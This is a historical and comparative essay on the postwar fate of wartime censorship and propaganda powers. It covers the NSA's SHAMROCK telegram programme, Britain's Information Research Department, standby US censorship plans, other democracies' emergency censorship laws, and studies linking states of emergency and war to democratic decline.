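During the war, military censors saw every international telegram and passed useful foreign ones to military intelligence. Censorship ended on 15 August 1945. Three days later the Army's code-breaking organisation, the Signal Security Agency, sent two representatives to New York to keep some of these telegrams coming. The main account of what followed is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans* (1976), by Frank Church's Senate committee. The Army wanted to photograph all government telegrams entering, leaving or crossing the United States, and three companies carried most of them.

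The first official the Army's men met at ITT "very definitely and finally refused". A vice-president of Western Union agreed to help unless the Attorney General ruled the copying illegal. On 21 August the Army's men returned to ITT and suggested to a vice-president that his company would not want to be the only one refusing. He spoke to ITT's president that day, at most three days after the first refusal, and the president agreed, provided the Attorney General did not find the programme illegal. RCA's president was also willing but wanted to hear from the Attorney General first.

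The companies' own lawyers all advised against taking part. The Army's representatives reported that the executives feared a civil court might disagree with the chief lawyers of the Army and Navy, who had approved the plan. They said the executives also worried that the communications workers' union, which had often reported minor breaches of the federal rules, might expose a major one.

The committee found no document proving that the Attorney General, Tom Clark, gave the assurances the companies wanted. ITT and Western Union had nevertheless begun taking part by 1 September, and were already supplying telegrams in secret when President Truman signed the formal order closing the Office of Censorship on 28 September. RCA had joined by 9 October.

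The programme, codenamed SHAMROCK, preserved only the government's wartime power to read messages sent abroad. Wartime censors could also delay, reword or stop a cable, but under SHAMROCK the Army only copied cables, which arrived unchanged.

### The attempt to make it legal

By 1947 the companies wanted the President's protection as well. On 16 December, five months after Congress repealed the wartime censorship power, Defense Secretary James Forrestal met representatives of ITT and RCA. Saying he spoke for Truman, he assured them that their help was essential to the national interest and that they would not be prosecuted. He warned them that he could not bind his successors.

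In June 1948 Forrestal's office tried to amend Section 605 of the Communications Act of 1934, which restricted the disclosure of private messages. The amendment would have let agencies chosen by the President obtain the radio and wire messages of foreign governments. Officials told the chairmen of the Senate and House Judiciary Committees why they needed it. The Senate committee approved the amendment in a closed session, but not unanimously, and left its chairman to decide whether to send it to the full Senate. Forrestal's representative then told the chairman that the department "did not desire an airing of the whole matter on the Floor". The bill apparently went no further. One defence official thought the effort had still given them enough support to continue as before.

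Officials kept the programme secret rather than risk the debate that making it lawful could have caused, which would have revealed it. Some members of Congress knew enough in 1948 to ask whether the copying was already happening, but the executive faced no further vote on it. The companies sought assurances again in 1949, apparently for the last time. Louis Tordella, a senior official who oversaw SHAMROCK from 1958 to 1974, testified that as far as he knew, no president after Truman had been aware of it.

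### From foreign governments to American protesters

RCA handed over paper tapes of all its international messages, on the unwritten understanding that the Army would select only certain foreign ones. ITT also gave access to everything. Western Union had its own employees film selected messages, and in New York a courier collected the film at about four each morning. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, took over the programme when the agency was created in 1952. There was so much paper that NSA staff probably could not have searched the telegrams for particular content.

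RCA began storing messages on magnetic tape in 1963, and by the next year the NSA could sort them by computer. Other agencies gave the NSA watch lists of names, which from 1967 included Americans active in the civil rights and anti-war movements, and the NSA could now pick out these people's telegrams. In the programme's later years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month. The companies never asked what the NSA was doing with their customers' messages and were never told.

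The Army had kept its access to the telegrams because of the war. Almost twenty years later, computers made that access far more intrusive, without any new emergency law. This fits Posner and Vermeule's view that technology explains the growth of executive power better than emergencies do.

Secrecy limited how officials could use the programme. In 1970 the heads of the intelligence agencies considered passing it to the FBI to learn more about unrest at home. The FBI did not want the responsibility, and the NSA did not want to endanger its relations with the companies. This supports the argument that officials acting without clear legal authority have to be cautious. But the companies' right to refuse, which should have been the stronger protection, had little effect after August 1945. In 1968 a vice-president of Western Union International came across the NSA's microfilm machine in his company's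 transmission room. The courier who used it told the company he did not know the basis for the arrangement. The company kept taking part until 1972, when executives discovered the arrangement again and stopped it.

Defense Secretary James Schlesinger ended SHAMROCK on 15 May 1975. The NSA explained that the telegrams were no longer a valuable source and that the risk of exposure had increased, without citing any doubt about the programme's legality.

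### Britain's Information Research Department

On 8 January 1948, less than two years after the Ministry of Information closed, Attlee's Cabinet agreed to create a small anti-communist section in the Foreign Office. It became the Information Research Department (IRD). According to The National Archives' *Records of the Information Policy Department, Regional Information Department*, IRD worked confidentially to avoid accusations of interfering in other countries and to overcome party differences at home. The Foreign Office had already set up open departments for overseas publicity when the ministry closed, so IRD was a new response to the Cold War rather than a renamed wartime office.

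IRD's early staff included former members of the Political Warfare Executive, which had run Britain's wartime propaganda to enemy countries, according to the Dublin Review of Books. John Rayner, a wartime specialist in spreading rumours, later became second in command of IRD's forgers. His superior, Hans Welser, was an Austrian refugee whom the British had interned during the war, as Cormac explains in *Hans Welser and John Rayner* (2026). The executive had given up its control of BBC broadcasts without objecting, but a later government could still hire people with its propaganda skills.

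IRD had between 400 and 600 staff in the early 1960s, according to the BBC's *'Fake news' sent out by government department*. Its money came from the "secret vote", the intelligence budget that Parliament approved without examining the spending. The US Congress had been able to cut OWI's pamphlets in 1943 because it could see the budget, but British MPs had no such opportunity with IRD.

Most of the department's work was abroad, and some of it was crude. In 1963 it forged a press release from a communist youth organisation, with insulting remarks about African students, to turn Africans against the Soviet bloc. A news agency in Zanzibar reprinted it in full. Progressive International's *Britain's Secret 'Black Propaganda' Operations* (2026) describes leaflets from 1965 that called for cutting the "communist cancer" out of Indonesia, and argues that they helped incite massacres of leftists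 there. It is hard to tell how much the leaflets added to a campaign the Indonesian army was already leading, but the charge is far more serious than anything in the MOI's publicity record.

### Journalists, unions and the BBC

IRD's founders knew that using the department in Britain would be controversial. In December 1947 Christopher Mayhew, the junior minister who proposed it, suggested a book praising British social democracy. He advised against selling the book in Britain, since critics could call it "expenditure of taxpayers' money for internal political purposes", but he thought it would be extremely helpful to give copies privately to key people. Fletcher, Brock and Kelly (1978) quoted his memo in their *Observer* article, *How the FO waged secret propaganda war in Britain*.

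Within a year or so the department was secretly subsidising *Freedom First*, an anti-communist publication for trade unionists. It bought copies to distribute abroad, and Lucas (1995), in *The dirty tricks that were made in England*, adds that it paid a grossly inflated price and supplied the articles. IRD also paid the costs of Ampersand, a small publishing company whose director edited more than a hundred Background Books on current affairs. Respectable publishers issued the books, and IRD bought up copies of the titles it wanted.

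Attlee assured MPs in December 1945 that the BBC's independence would not change. Yet Lucas found in the first files the government released that the BBC had for a time been eager to carry official messages as news. The BBC's *How the UK secretly funded a Middle East news agency* describes how IRD arranged in 1969 for Reuters to start a Middle East service with secret government money that passed through the BBC. The government no longer had the BBC's wartime promise to obey its directions, so it relied on finding people who were willing to help.

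A journalist could be on IRD's list without being under its influence. Neal Ascherson, a young *Observer* reporter in 1960, passed a kind of inspection over lunch at a London club and then received secret bulletins by hand. He told the BBC that he found them stale, childish and "completely useless", and never relied on them. Sir Colin Crowe, a retired diplomat who reviewed IRD in 1976, compared its output to fertiliser, writing that you could not tell how much it had affected a particular crop and how much was due to the weather.

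### The English Desk

In 1951 Attlee's government gave IRD a section for propaganda inside Britain, known as the Home Desk or English Desk. Cormac and Lomas's *‘A cuckoo in the diplomatic service nest’* gives the most detailed account of it. The desk had only four staff for most of its existence. They gathered facts about communists, mainly from published sources, and gave them to selected politicians, journalists and trade unionists, who could use the material freely as long as they didn't reveal where it came from. In the early 1960s the desk sent 159 copies of a monthly summary to chosen readers. It also secretly drafted two pamphlets for IRIS, a small group that opposed communism in industry.

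The desk's best-known success was in the Electrical Trades Union, whose communist leaders were accused of rigging an election in 1959. Declassified UK, a campaigning news site, quotes a top-secret 1961 file in which the charge of conspiracy against them is called "a product of our action", and concludes that the desk inspired the allegations. But the High Court condemned the leaders for widespread ballot-rigging, so the desk had helped to expose real wrongdoing. Members were still entitled to know that the government was secretly taking sides in the union's affairs.

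A case from 1973 is harder to defend. The Marxist historian Eric Hobsbawm had published a book that praised the courage of the British and French communist parties in 1939. IRD wrote most of a reply for *The Times* and asked Lord Chalfont, a journalist and former minister, to publish it as his own. Chalfont was interested, then changed his mind. IRD gave much of the same material to the historian Robert Conquest, who promised to see whether he or his friends could use it. In October 1975 the *Daily Telegraph* ran an article by another historian, Donald Cameron Watt, based largely on this material. Watt may not have known that it came from IRD. His readers had no reason to discount it as government propaganda, though Hovland's experiments suggest they might have done so if they had known the source.

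From 1969 the desk's targets also widened to all domestic subversion, including Trotskyists, Black Power and Irish extremism. IRD's propaganda in Northern Ireland tried to portray the IRA as communist. Cormac (2016) argues in *The Information Research Department, Unattributable Propaganda, and Northern Ireland, 1971–1973* that the impetus came from the very top of government. In 1976 IRD officials discussed inspiring a newspaper attack on *World in Action*, a television series that investigated the British state, and a Foreign Office official suggested trying to stop one programme. IRD's head rejected the newspaper attack because it might attract more viewers.

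According to Gwinnett's *The demise of the information research department in 1977*, IRD also planted stories supporting Britain's application to join the European Economic Community. Membership was an ordinary political question, unrelated to war or communism, on which British voters and parties disagreed, and the government was using a secret department to help one side.

Officials worried about party politics and stopped briefing British journalists during the 1974 elections. But they also decided how much an elected prime minister should know. In January 1974 the desk began a weekly digest of subversive statements. The Cabinet Secretary assumed it would stop if Labour won the coming election, and Thomas Brimelow, the head of the Foreign Office, suggested not telling Harold Wilson about it. If a new government wanted such a digest, Brimelow noted, they could start it again "as if from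 scratch".

Wilson won and agreed the next year to suspend most of the desk's work. The government needed the unions' co-operation for its pay agreement, and the Cabinet Secretary feared that exposure of the desk would embarrass the government. The desk was to reduce its contacts gradually to a discreet few, because stopping suddenly would have looked suspicious.

### The closure of 1977

In February 1978 the MP Neil Kinnock asked when and why IRD had ended. According to Hansard (1978), the minister Evan Luard answered that it had stopped work on 30 April 1977, for reasons of policy and economy. He said its job had been to prepare reports for British missions abroad, with copies to some interested people at home, including journalists and broadcasters. He did not mention the English Desk, pre-written articles or forgeries, so his answer made IRD sound like a research service.

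Gwinnett argues that IRD closed mainly to save money, and that its unattributable work continued with Prime Minister James Callaghan's approval. The National Archives' history supports this. A new Overseas Information Department took over producing material both with and without the government's name on it. The *Guardian* journalist Hella Pick reported that the successor was much smaller but had a wider brief to support British interests. Pick had herself been on IRD's lists of journalists to whom it offered material, though not all of them accepted it.

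The section that studied subversion at home also survived. Its head complained in July 1978 that the 1975 limits still constrained him, but Cormac and Lomas could not trace the section after that. Britain had therefore cut its covert propaganda considerably, and had nearly ended the domestic part before IRD closed, but it had not given up the practice. Gwinnett notes that the organisation was still in place when Margaret Thatcher wanted to step up propaganda against the Soviet Union.

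### Censors in reserve

On 24 August 1945, days after ending American press censorship, Byron Price sent Truman a confidential memorandum proposing a permanent National Censorship Planning Commission. *Censorship Planning* (1946), a memo by an Army colonel in the CIA's forerunner, summarises his argument that the country had entered the war without a co-ordinated censorship plan, trained specialists or the right equipment, and that contradictory Army and Navy policies had led to delays. Price wanted future plans to cover the press, broadcasting and the legal authority for censorship, as well as how to end it when the fighting stopped.

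The proposal moved slowly. In May 1946 the Bureau of the Budget was still holding it, waiting for the new intelligence authorities to take it on. The Army was writing manuals and histories, and its censorship office was about to shrink to one officer and three civilians. The Navy objected to Price's view that a civilian agency should run censorship. The disagreement mattered because a plan for civilian, voluntary censorship might prevent a harsher military system in the next emergency. The British police raids of September 1939 had shown the danger of letting officials improvise. But a government that has censors and a code ready may start using them sooner.

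By the 1960s a standby Office of Censorship had a headquarters under a science building at Western Maryland College, now McDaniel College. The office later became the Wartime Information Security Program, or WISP (LaFrance 2005, *U.S. Office of Censorship/Wartime Information Security Program*). After a nuclear attack, it was to censor the American news media and all communications entering or leaving the country. An eight-member team at the college would have supervised thousands of censors elsewhere.

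The journalist David Wise revealed the site in *The Politics of Lying* (1973). The press code ran to seven single-spaced pages, and officials described it as voluntary, as Price's had been. According to Asch's *The Ladies of Lewis* (2018), one of the eight designated censors was the college's director of buildings, a retired colonel whom the government had appointed in 1966. The responsible federal office replied that nobody had ever censored anything there and that the site now stored records. But it did admit to "a contingency planning responsibility" for wartime information security, according to the Historical Society of Carroll County's *Carroll Yesteryears*.

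The date WISP ended is less clear. Asch writes that Congress stopped funding it in 1974, after the Watergate scandal, but that the bunker stayed open until 2000. Women from the town practised sending coded messages there once a month, so that the Department of Agriculture could work from the college after an attack. LaFrance writes that the site closed around 1990. According to McDaniel College's *Wartime Information Security Program, Box 36, 1960-1986*, the college's papers on WISP run to 1986 and are open only with permission from its president's office. The later papers may concern only the building. The end of funding is a good reason to think the programme stopped, but it doesn't show what happened to the code or whether another office kept a copy.

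### How the secrets came out

| Activity | Running by | Public knowledge | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | 1945 | 1975 | 30 | A Senate inquiry and newspapers |
| IRD | 1948 | 1978 | 30 | Newspapers |
| IRD's English Desk | 1951 | 1998 | 47 | Private papers and interviews |
| IRD's forgeries | 1963 | 2019 or later | At least 56 | Released files |
| Standby censorship headquarters | 1966 | 1973 | At least 7 | A journalist's book |

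Newspapers reported on IRD only after it had closed, and first reported on SHAMROCK two months after Schlesinger had stopped it. But fear of exposure helped to end SHAMROCK and to restrain the English Desk.

The Church Committee first asked the NSA about SHAMROCK in June 1975 but did not get a detailed briefing until September. The agency assured the committee that it had examined all its documents. Church read an account into the public record that November, despite the NSA's objections. In the debate over publication, Senator Barry Goldwater remarked that many of his colleagues had read other people's letters as wartime censors. Senator Charles Mathias, who had done so in the Navy, replied that the censors had acted under a law.

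In March 1976 the committee learned of a file that a junior NSA employee had been keeping, and in April nine more documents turned up in the National Archives. The new papers showed that the companies had been approached in August 1945, not in 1947 as Church's account had said. The programme had therefore begun within days of the end of wartime censorship, though the later date had made it look like a product of the early Cold War.

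British officials controlled disclosure more tightly. In 1997 the Cabinet Secretary was unwilling to release papers that revealed the English Desk's existence. The government twice refused a freedom of information request made in October 2010, and opened the first files only in 2012, after pressure from the independent Information Commissioner. By then, many of the records no longer existed. Members of the committee that discussed the desk's operations had to destroy each set of minutes when the next arrived, and the desk's working papers have not survived.

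### What would show that nothing remains

The longer a suspected secret programme goes unrevealed, the stronger the evidence that it never existed. Suppose a secret programme has a 3 per cent chance of exposure each year. It would have a 74 per cent chance of still being secret after ten years, and about a 9 per cent chance after eighty. Someone who initially thought it 50 per cent likely that such a programme existed should lower that estimate to about 42 per cent after ten years of silence and 8 per cent after eighty. The true rate of exposure is unknown, and destroying records would reduce it. Still, the calculation suggests that historians have probably found most of the large programmes that began in 1945, while the lack of news about recent programmes is only weak evidence that there are none.

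An official denial is weak evidence. Luard's answer was accurate but incomplete, and NSA officials may have believed the assurance they gave. People outside the agency would provide better evidence if they could inspect secret budgets, question junior staff and visit the companies involved. None of the telegraph companies could find a written agreement, but an executive at Western Union International found the machine. Surveillance on that scale needs equipment or regular deliveries, and a standby censorship office needs rooms and designated censors. But the English Desk needed only four officials and a list of people to telephone, so an inspector could easily miss something like it.

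## Whether other democracies gave up similar powers

Secret programmes are hard to trace in any country, so other democracies are easiest to compare by what their governments did openly. Britain and the United States were well placed to give up powers in 1945 because they had beaten foreign states and neither faced a strong armed opponent at home. Democracies without those advantages are a harder test of whether governments give up such powers.

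| Country | Instrument | Legal basis | When it ended | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Wartime Information Board; press censorship | Cabinet order for the board; War Measures Act of 1914 for censorship | 1945 | The government invoked the Act again in 1970 |
| Australia | Department of Information, for publicity and censorship | National Security Act of 1939 for censorship | Censorship in 1945; department in March 1950 | An overseas news bureau continued |
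| France | Ministry of Information; state radio and television | State broadcasting monopoly | Ministry in 1974; monopoly in 1982 | Ministers steered television news in the 1960s |
| India | Ministry of Information and Broadcasting; press censorship | Defence rules of 1971 for censorship | Censorship in 1977; ministry still exists | The ministry blocked online videos in 2023 |
| Ireland | Press censorship | Emergency Powers Act of 1939, under a declared emergency | Censorship in 1945; Act in 1946; emergency in 1976 | A new emergency from 1976 to 1995, without wartime press censorship |
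| Israel | Military censorship | British regulations of 1945 | Still in force | Continuous |
| Ukraine | Joint television news | Security council decision of March 2022 | Still on air in October 2026 | None yet |

Canada, Australia, Ireland and India all stopped censoring newspapers once the war or emergency was over. They differed much more on ministries, broadcasting and laws that would let a later government censor again.

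### Canada and Australia

Canada opened a Bureau of Public Information in December 1939 and replaced it with the Wartime Information Board in September 1942, after the bureau had trouble getting information out. The board supervised the release of war news, opened offices abroad and ran some of the country's first opinion polls. The documentary film-maker John Grierson managed it while running the National Film Board. Towards the end of the war, the Wartime Information Board published pamphlets on Canada's post-war problems, which could have led to a peacetime role.

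The Canadian government closed its Wartime Information Board in the autumn of 1945 and gave the board's overseas publicity work to a small Canadian Information Service, which the foreign ministry later absorbed. Truman divided the work of the US Office of War Information in much the same way that autumn.

Canada's censorship law lasted much longer than the board. Under the War Measures Act of 1914, the cabinet could censor publications by order once it declared that a war or insurrection existed or was feared. Pierre Trudeau's government used the Act in October 1970, without asking Parliament first, after Quebec separatists kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister. Its regulations made it a crime to pass on statements on the separatist group's behalf, and police arrested nearly 500 people. Parliament replaced the Act in 1988.

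Australia kept its Department of Information for more than four years after the war. Robert Menzies's government had created it in September 1939 to handle propaganda and censorship, and Menzies was briefly its minister. Labor took office in 1941, and from 1943 the minister was Arthur Calwell, who often clashed with the newspapers. In April 1944 police seized copies of Sydney papers that had defied his censors. The publishers went to the High Court, and the government then agreed to a code that confined censorship to matters of defence.

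Censorship stopped in 1945, but Labor kept the department, and Calwell remained its minister until the party lost the December 1949 election. Menzies returned to power and abolished the department within three months, dividing its functions among others. The bureau that publicised Australia abroad survived and eventually became part of the foreign ministry.

The Australian dates are stronger evidence than the British ones that party rivalry was a cause of closure, because the department outlasted the war and the new government quickly closed it. But Menzies had founded the department himself, so he is unlikely to have objected on principle to a government information department in wartime.

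### France's minister and the evening news

France created its information ministry in March 1938 and kept it until May 1974, apart from a few years after 1969. The ministry's peacetime power came mainly from broadcasting. After the liberation the state took a monopoly on radio and later television, so a minister who could influence one organisation could influence all domestic broadcast news.

Alain Peyrefitte, who became France's Minister of Information in 1962, later recalled that his predecessor showed him a row of desk buttons for summoning the heads of radio, television and television news, and advised him to call them every afternoon to settle the main lines of the evening bulletin. In 1968 many broadcasting journalists went on strike, partly over this kind of interference, and the government had dozens of them dismissed or transferred.

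The French minister had closer control of the news than the British ministry ever had over the BBC's home news, even in wartime. Radcliffe thought that directing the bulletins would take a second newsroom, but the French minister needed only a few telephone calls, because the people he rang owed their jobs to the government and did the editing for him.

President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing's government closed the ministry in 1974 and broke up the state broadcaster, but the broadcasting monopoly lasted until 1982. A French emergency law passed in 1955, during the Algerian war, also let officials control newspapers and broadcasts. Parliament removed this power in November 2015, days after the terrorist attacks in Paris and during a state of emergency. The same law gave the Interior Minister a narrower power to block websites that promoted terrorism.

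### India's wartime rules

India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting descends from a department that the colonial government set up in 1941. After independence in 1947, the ministry ran All India Radio, which had a monopoly on radio broadcasting. Newspapers were private and mostly free of censorship.

In December 1971, during a war with Pakistan, India declared an emergency and made defence rules that allowed press censorship. The war lasted two weeks, but the emergency was still in force on the night of 25 June 1975, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had a second one declared on grounds of internal disturbance. A court had just ruled her election invalid. Officials cut the electricity to many of Delhi's newspapers that night, and the next day the government used the 1971 rules to require papers to submit their copy before publication. It later merged the country's four news agencies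 into one.

The censorship lasted 21 months. In March 1977 Gandhi lost an election she had called, and the emergency ended. The new government split the news agencies up again and narrowed the grounds for declaring an emergency. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a comparative study, a constitutional amendment that had limited the courts' power to review emergency declarations was also later reversed.

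India therefore both abused its powers and gave them up. The rules of 1971 became a standby power, which a prime minister in political trouble used against her critics. Voters then removed her, but they could do so only because she held the election and accepted the result.

In January 2023 the ministry used emergency powers in India's internet rules to order YouTube and Twitter to block links to a BBC documentary about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. India was not under a state of emergency at the time. It had not declared one during the Covid pandemic either, when it imposed a national lockdown by executive decree. *This time is different?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2021) suggests that the memory of past abuse had made formal emergencies too unpopular. If so, the experience of 1975 discouraged Indian governments from declaring emergencies more than from using emergency powers.

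### Israel and Ireland

The British authorities in Palestine issued the Defence (Emergency) Regulations in September 1945, within weeks of the end of press censorship in Britain. The regulations let a censor forbid publications and demand copy in advance. Radcliffe said no regulation in operation had ever done this to newspapers in Britain. Jewish lawyers in Palestine condemned the regulations. Israel kept them after its founding in 1948, although Yaakov Shimshon Shapira, who became its first attorney general that year, had been one of their fiercest critics.

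The regulations are still the legal basis for Israel's military censorship, but an agreement between editors and the army softened them. Under the agreement, newspapers submit stories on listed security subjects, a system similar to Britain's wartime arrangement. In 1984 the authorities closed the newspaper *Hadashot* for several days after it published news connected with the deaths of two captured bus hijackers, who had been alive when the security services took them away.

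Israel's Supreme Court narrowed the censor's power in 1989. The case concerned a newspaper that wanted to criticise the head of the Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, and the court ruled that the censor could stop a story only if it was nearly certain to cause real harm to security. Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 1948, but the 1945 regulations do not depend on it, so ending the emergency would not end the censorship.

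Ireland's formal state of emergency was a poor guide to what its government was doing. In September 1939 its parliament amended the constitution so that it could declare an emergency over a war in which Ireland was neutral. Irish censors were in some ways stricter than British ones, because they suppressed opinions and reports of atrocities that might seem to favour one side. The censorship ended in May 1945, and the Emergency Powers Act lapsed the next year.

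Ireland's wartime declaration of emergency stayed in force until 1 September 1976. For thirty years it protected any emergency law parliament passed from constitutional challenge, but no wartime censorship operated under it. On the day parliament ended it, members declared another emergency over the conflict in Northern Ireland. That emergency lasted until 1995.

The most important Irish control on news in those years came from an ordinary law, not from the emergency declaration, which was idle. From 1971 to 1994 ministers used the Broadcasting Authority Act of 1960 to keep spokesmen for the IRA, and later for the political party Sinn Féin, off radio and television. In 1972 the government dismissed the whole governing board of the state broadcaster, RTÉ, after it carried a report of an interview with an IRA leader.

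### Threat, inheritance and broadcasting

Continuing danger, the most obvious reason for a government to keep such powers, fits only some of the cases. It fits Israel, which has fought repeated wars. But French ministers were still steering the television news years after the Algerian war ended in 1962, and Indira Gandhi's censorship began more than three years after India's war with Pakistan. Ireland had an armed conflict on its border from 1969 and restricted broadcasting, but did not bring back newspaper censorship.

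Some of these censorship powers came from colonial rule. Israel took over rules that British officials had written for a population with no vote, and India modelled its defence laws on colonial ones. This inheritance made censorship easier to keep or copy, but later governments still chose to use it. India wrote its 1971 rules itself, and Israel could have repealed the British ones at any time. France had no colonial ruler to inherit such powers from.

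Differences in broadcasting better explain how far governments controlled opinion in peacetime. In France, India and Ireland, ministers could give orders to the main domestic broadcaster or dismiss the people who ran it. Canada and Australia also had public broadcasters, but these were more independent of ministers, so public ownership alone did not give a government control. In the United States, private companies owned the domestic stations.

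Seven countries are too few for a firm conclusion, particularly as India had a colonial legacy, a hostile neighbour and a state broadcaster all at once. But they suggest that Britain and the United States were fairly typical in ending wartime press censorship and less typical in how little control ministers kept over domestic broadcast news.

### Do emergencies cause democratic decline?

Political scientists have compared states of emergency across many more countries, but most of their studies measure the overall health of democracy, of which press freedom is only one part.

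The best-known estimate comes from Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney, who studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016. The first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), found that democracies were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The next, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75 per cent for the same number of countries and the same years. They published the work in a journal in 2021. The change suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on how researchers model it.

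The researchers used data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries' institutions. The data contained 54 cases of substantial democratic erosion or breakdown. In a summary for general readers, Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), they explained that they had allowed for other influences such as economic development and inequality.

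The effect of a 59 or 75 per cent rise depends on how common decline is to begin with. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 democracies would start to decline in an ordinary year. Under an emergency, the number would be about 80 on the first estimate and 88 on the second, so more than 900 would not. Lührmann and Rooney also reported that 86 per cent of democracies collapsed when an emergency coincided with significant decline, but that figure covers countries already in serious trouble and can't be applied to the typical emergency.

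They argue that this happens because an emergency gives a leader both extra power and a respectable reason to use it. They add that if the leader then loses office, successors may also be slow to restore the old rules while they establish themselves. Menzies and India's 1977 government are exceptions, since both came to power and undid what their predecessors had kept or done.

The main difficulty is that threatened states declare more emergencies, and a country with riots, a failed coup or an economic collapse may lose its democracy whether or not anyone declares one. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments were more likely to declare emergencies over political turmoil during an economic crisis. Allowing for average income and inequality does not remove this problem, because neither measures how frightened or divided a country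 is in a particular month. Lührmann and Rooney's comparison of an emergency to a fever reflects this problem, since a fever may be a symptom of the illness as well as a danger in itself.

Comparing different kinds of emergency can partly test whether emergency powers by themselves weaken democracy. If they do, democracy should also decline after natural disasters, which can strike healthy democracies as easily as failing ones. In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz studied consolidated democracies from 1973 to 2018 and found no such decline. Emergencies declared over man-made events inside the country were associated with decline. Abuse was less likely where the high court was independent and opposition parties could investigate the government.

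Peltz's result weakens the claim that any emergency leads to democratic decline. It does not show whether unrest damages democracy directly or gives governments a better excuse to act against opponents. That excuse is weaker after a flood, for example, when a government would find it hard to present a critical newspaper as an ally of the enemy.

Case studies can show the mechanism more clearly, but not how often it operates. In *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, Dagan and Benvenisty (2026) compared South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, which had all been democracies for at least 15 years before their democratic systems began to erode. Turkey's government closed media outlets under the emergency that followed the failed coup of 2016. A new owner can also change a newspaper's politics without any emergency law. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary repeatedly used emergencies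 to widen its powers, but it reshaped the media largely through friendly businesses, according to the Israel Democracy Institute.

Democracy had eroded in all five countries, so the comparison cannot show how many emergencies do no harm. Ireland spent more than half a century under declared emergencies and remained a democracy. South Korea nearly lost its democracy in one night. President Yoon Suk-Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the army's first order put all news media under military control. Crowds gathered, parliamentary staff resisted, some of the security forces hesitated, and the attempt collapsed within hours.

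### Emergencies during the pandemic

Because Covid threatened many countries at about the same time, researchers had an unusual chance to compare how their governments responded. By 10 May 2020, 99 governments, about half the world's total, had declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt asked whether the disease or the prospect of more power explained which governments did so. They scored each constitution by the extra powers it gives a government in an emergency, such as the power to censor the media, suspend rights or dissolve parliament.

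Governments were more likely to declare an emergency when it would give them more extra powers. Among democracies, this also depended on whether leaders could already rule by decree. Where decree powers were weak, the estimated chance of a declaration was 79 per cent, however large the extra powers were. Where decree powers were strong, it was 60 per cent if the extra powers were large and 41 per cent if they were small. Leaders who could already act alone apparently had less need to declare an emergency, as in India.

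Both self-interest and the severity of the epidemic seem to have influenced whether governments declared a state of emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt concluded that severity was irrelevant, but their own results do not quite support this, since governments were more likely to declare one as infections rose.

They also counted 132 actions against journalists, including arrests, bans on reporting and new laws against "fake news". Governments that had declared an emergency were no more likely to take such action than those that had not. In many countries officials already had the means to harass reporters without declaring an emergency. The contents of the constitution did seem to matter in autocracies, where 52 per cent of those with generous emergency powers arrested journalists, compared with 16 per cent of those with limited ones.

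Unlawful emergency declarations are another measure of abuse. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) classed 115 of 853 declarations, or about 13 per cent, as unlawful, and found autocracies more likely than democracies to violate their constitutions. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found the reverse during the pandemic, when unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies and a stronger rule of law raised the risk. One possible reason is that democracies have more rules to break when they act in a hurry.

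Written guarantees of press freedom have also performed poorly. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *State of Emergency* (2024) examines media freedom after terrorist attacks in up to 83 countries between 1993 and 2013. Neither explicit protection for the media nor constitutional guarantees of independent courts prevented governments from restricting the press. Countries whose constitutions did not protect press freedom had, on average, the freest media. The guarantees themselves are unlikely to do harm, since some countries with a long tradition of press freedom never put it in their constitutions, and others added protection because they had reason to worry.

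### War and censorship since 1948

*War and Democratic Backsliding* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2026), a study closer to the circumstances of the 1940s, compared countries that entered 135 conflicts since 1948 with countries in the same region that stayed at peace. When a conflict began, the V-Dem democracy scores of the countries involved fell by about 3 per cent relative to those of the peaceful countries. The gap was 13 per cent after ten years, although the typical conflict lasted only three years. Media censorship also increased and was still higher after a decade.

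The "decline" is relative to a country at peace, so a country that fought can show one without becoming less democratic than it was at the start. Suppose two countries both score 0.50, and the peaceful one improves over ten years by 16 per cent, the average change in the data, to 0.58. The country that fought would score 13 per cent lower than that, or about 0.50, roughly where it began.

Benmelech and Monteiro checked whether countries that went to war already differed from the rest. They found that undemocratic countries were no more likely to enter a conflict, and that countries heading for war had been improving slightly faster than the others, so the later gap is unlikely to be the continuation of an earlier decline. Governments that became more autocratic were also no more likely to win, which weakens the usual excuse for censorship and purges.

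The damage appeared in civil wars but not in wars between states. It was concentrated in countries fighting for the first time, ethnically divided societies, and democracies whose governments had few resources. Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia fought other states in the Second World War and had capable governments, so their return to ordinary politics is roughly what these results would predict. The data begin too late to include that war, and only about 30 of the 135 conflicts were between states, a small sample for concluding that such wars do no harm.

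Peltz's findings support the same conclusion. The worst cases in both studies involve an enemy inside the country, which is when a government can most easily treat its critics as part of the threat. India's censorship in 1975, Turkey's in 2016 and Britain's ban on the *Daily Worker* all fit this pattern.

### Ukraine's joint television news

The government of Ukraine, a democracy at war with Russia, has taken more direct control of television news than Britain or the United States did in the 1940s. On 19 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, President Volodymyr Zelensky put into effect a decision of the National Security and Defence Council on a single information policy under martial law. The national channels merged their news into one round-the-clock programme, United News, and took turns filling the airtime. The original participants were four commercial groups,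 parliament's own channel and the public broadcaster, Suspilne. In April 2022, three channels sympathetic to the opposition lost their places on the digital broadcasting network.

The legal terms tie the programme to martial law, which parliament has renewed about every 90 days. That gives it an end point of the kind Rossiter wanted, but no one knows when it will come. The council acted without a new law on broadcasting, so parliament has not voted separately on whether the joint news is still necessary.

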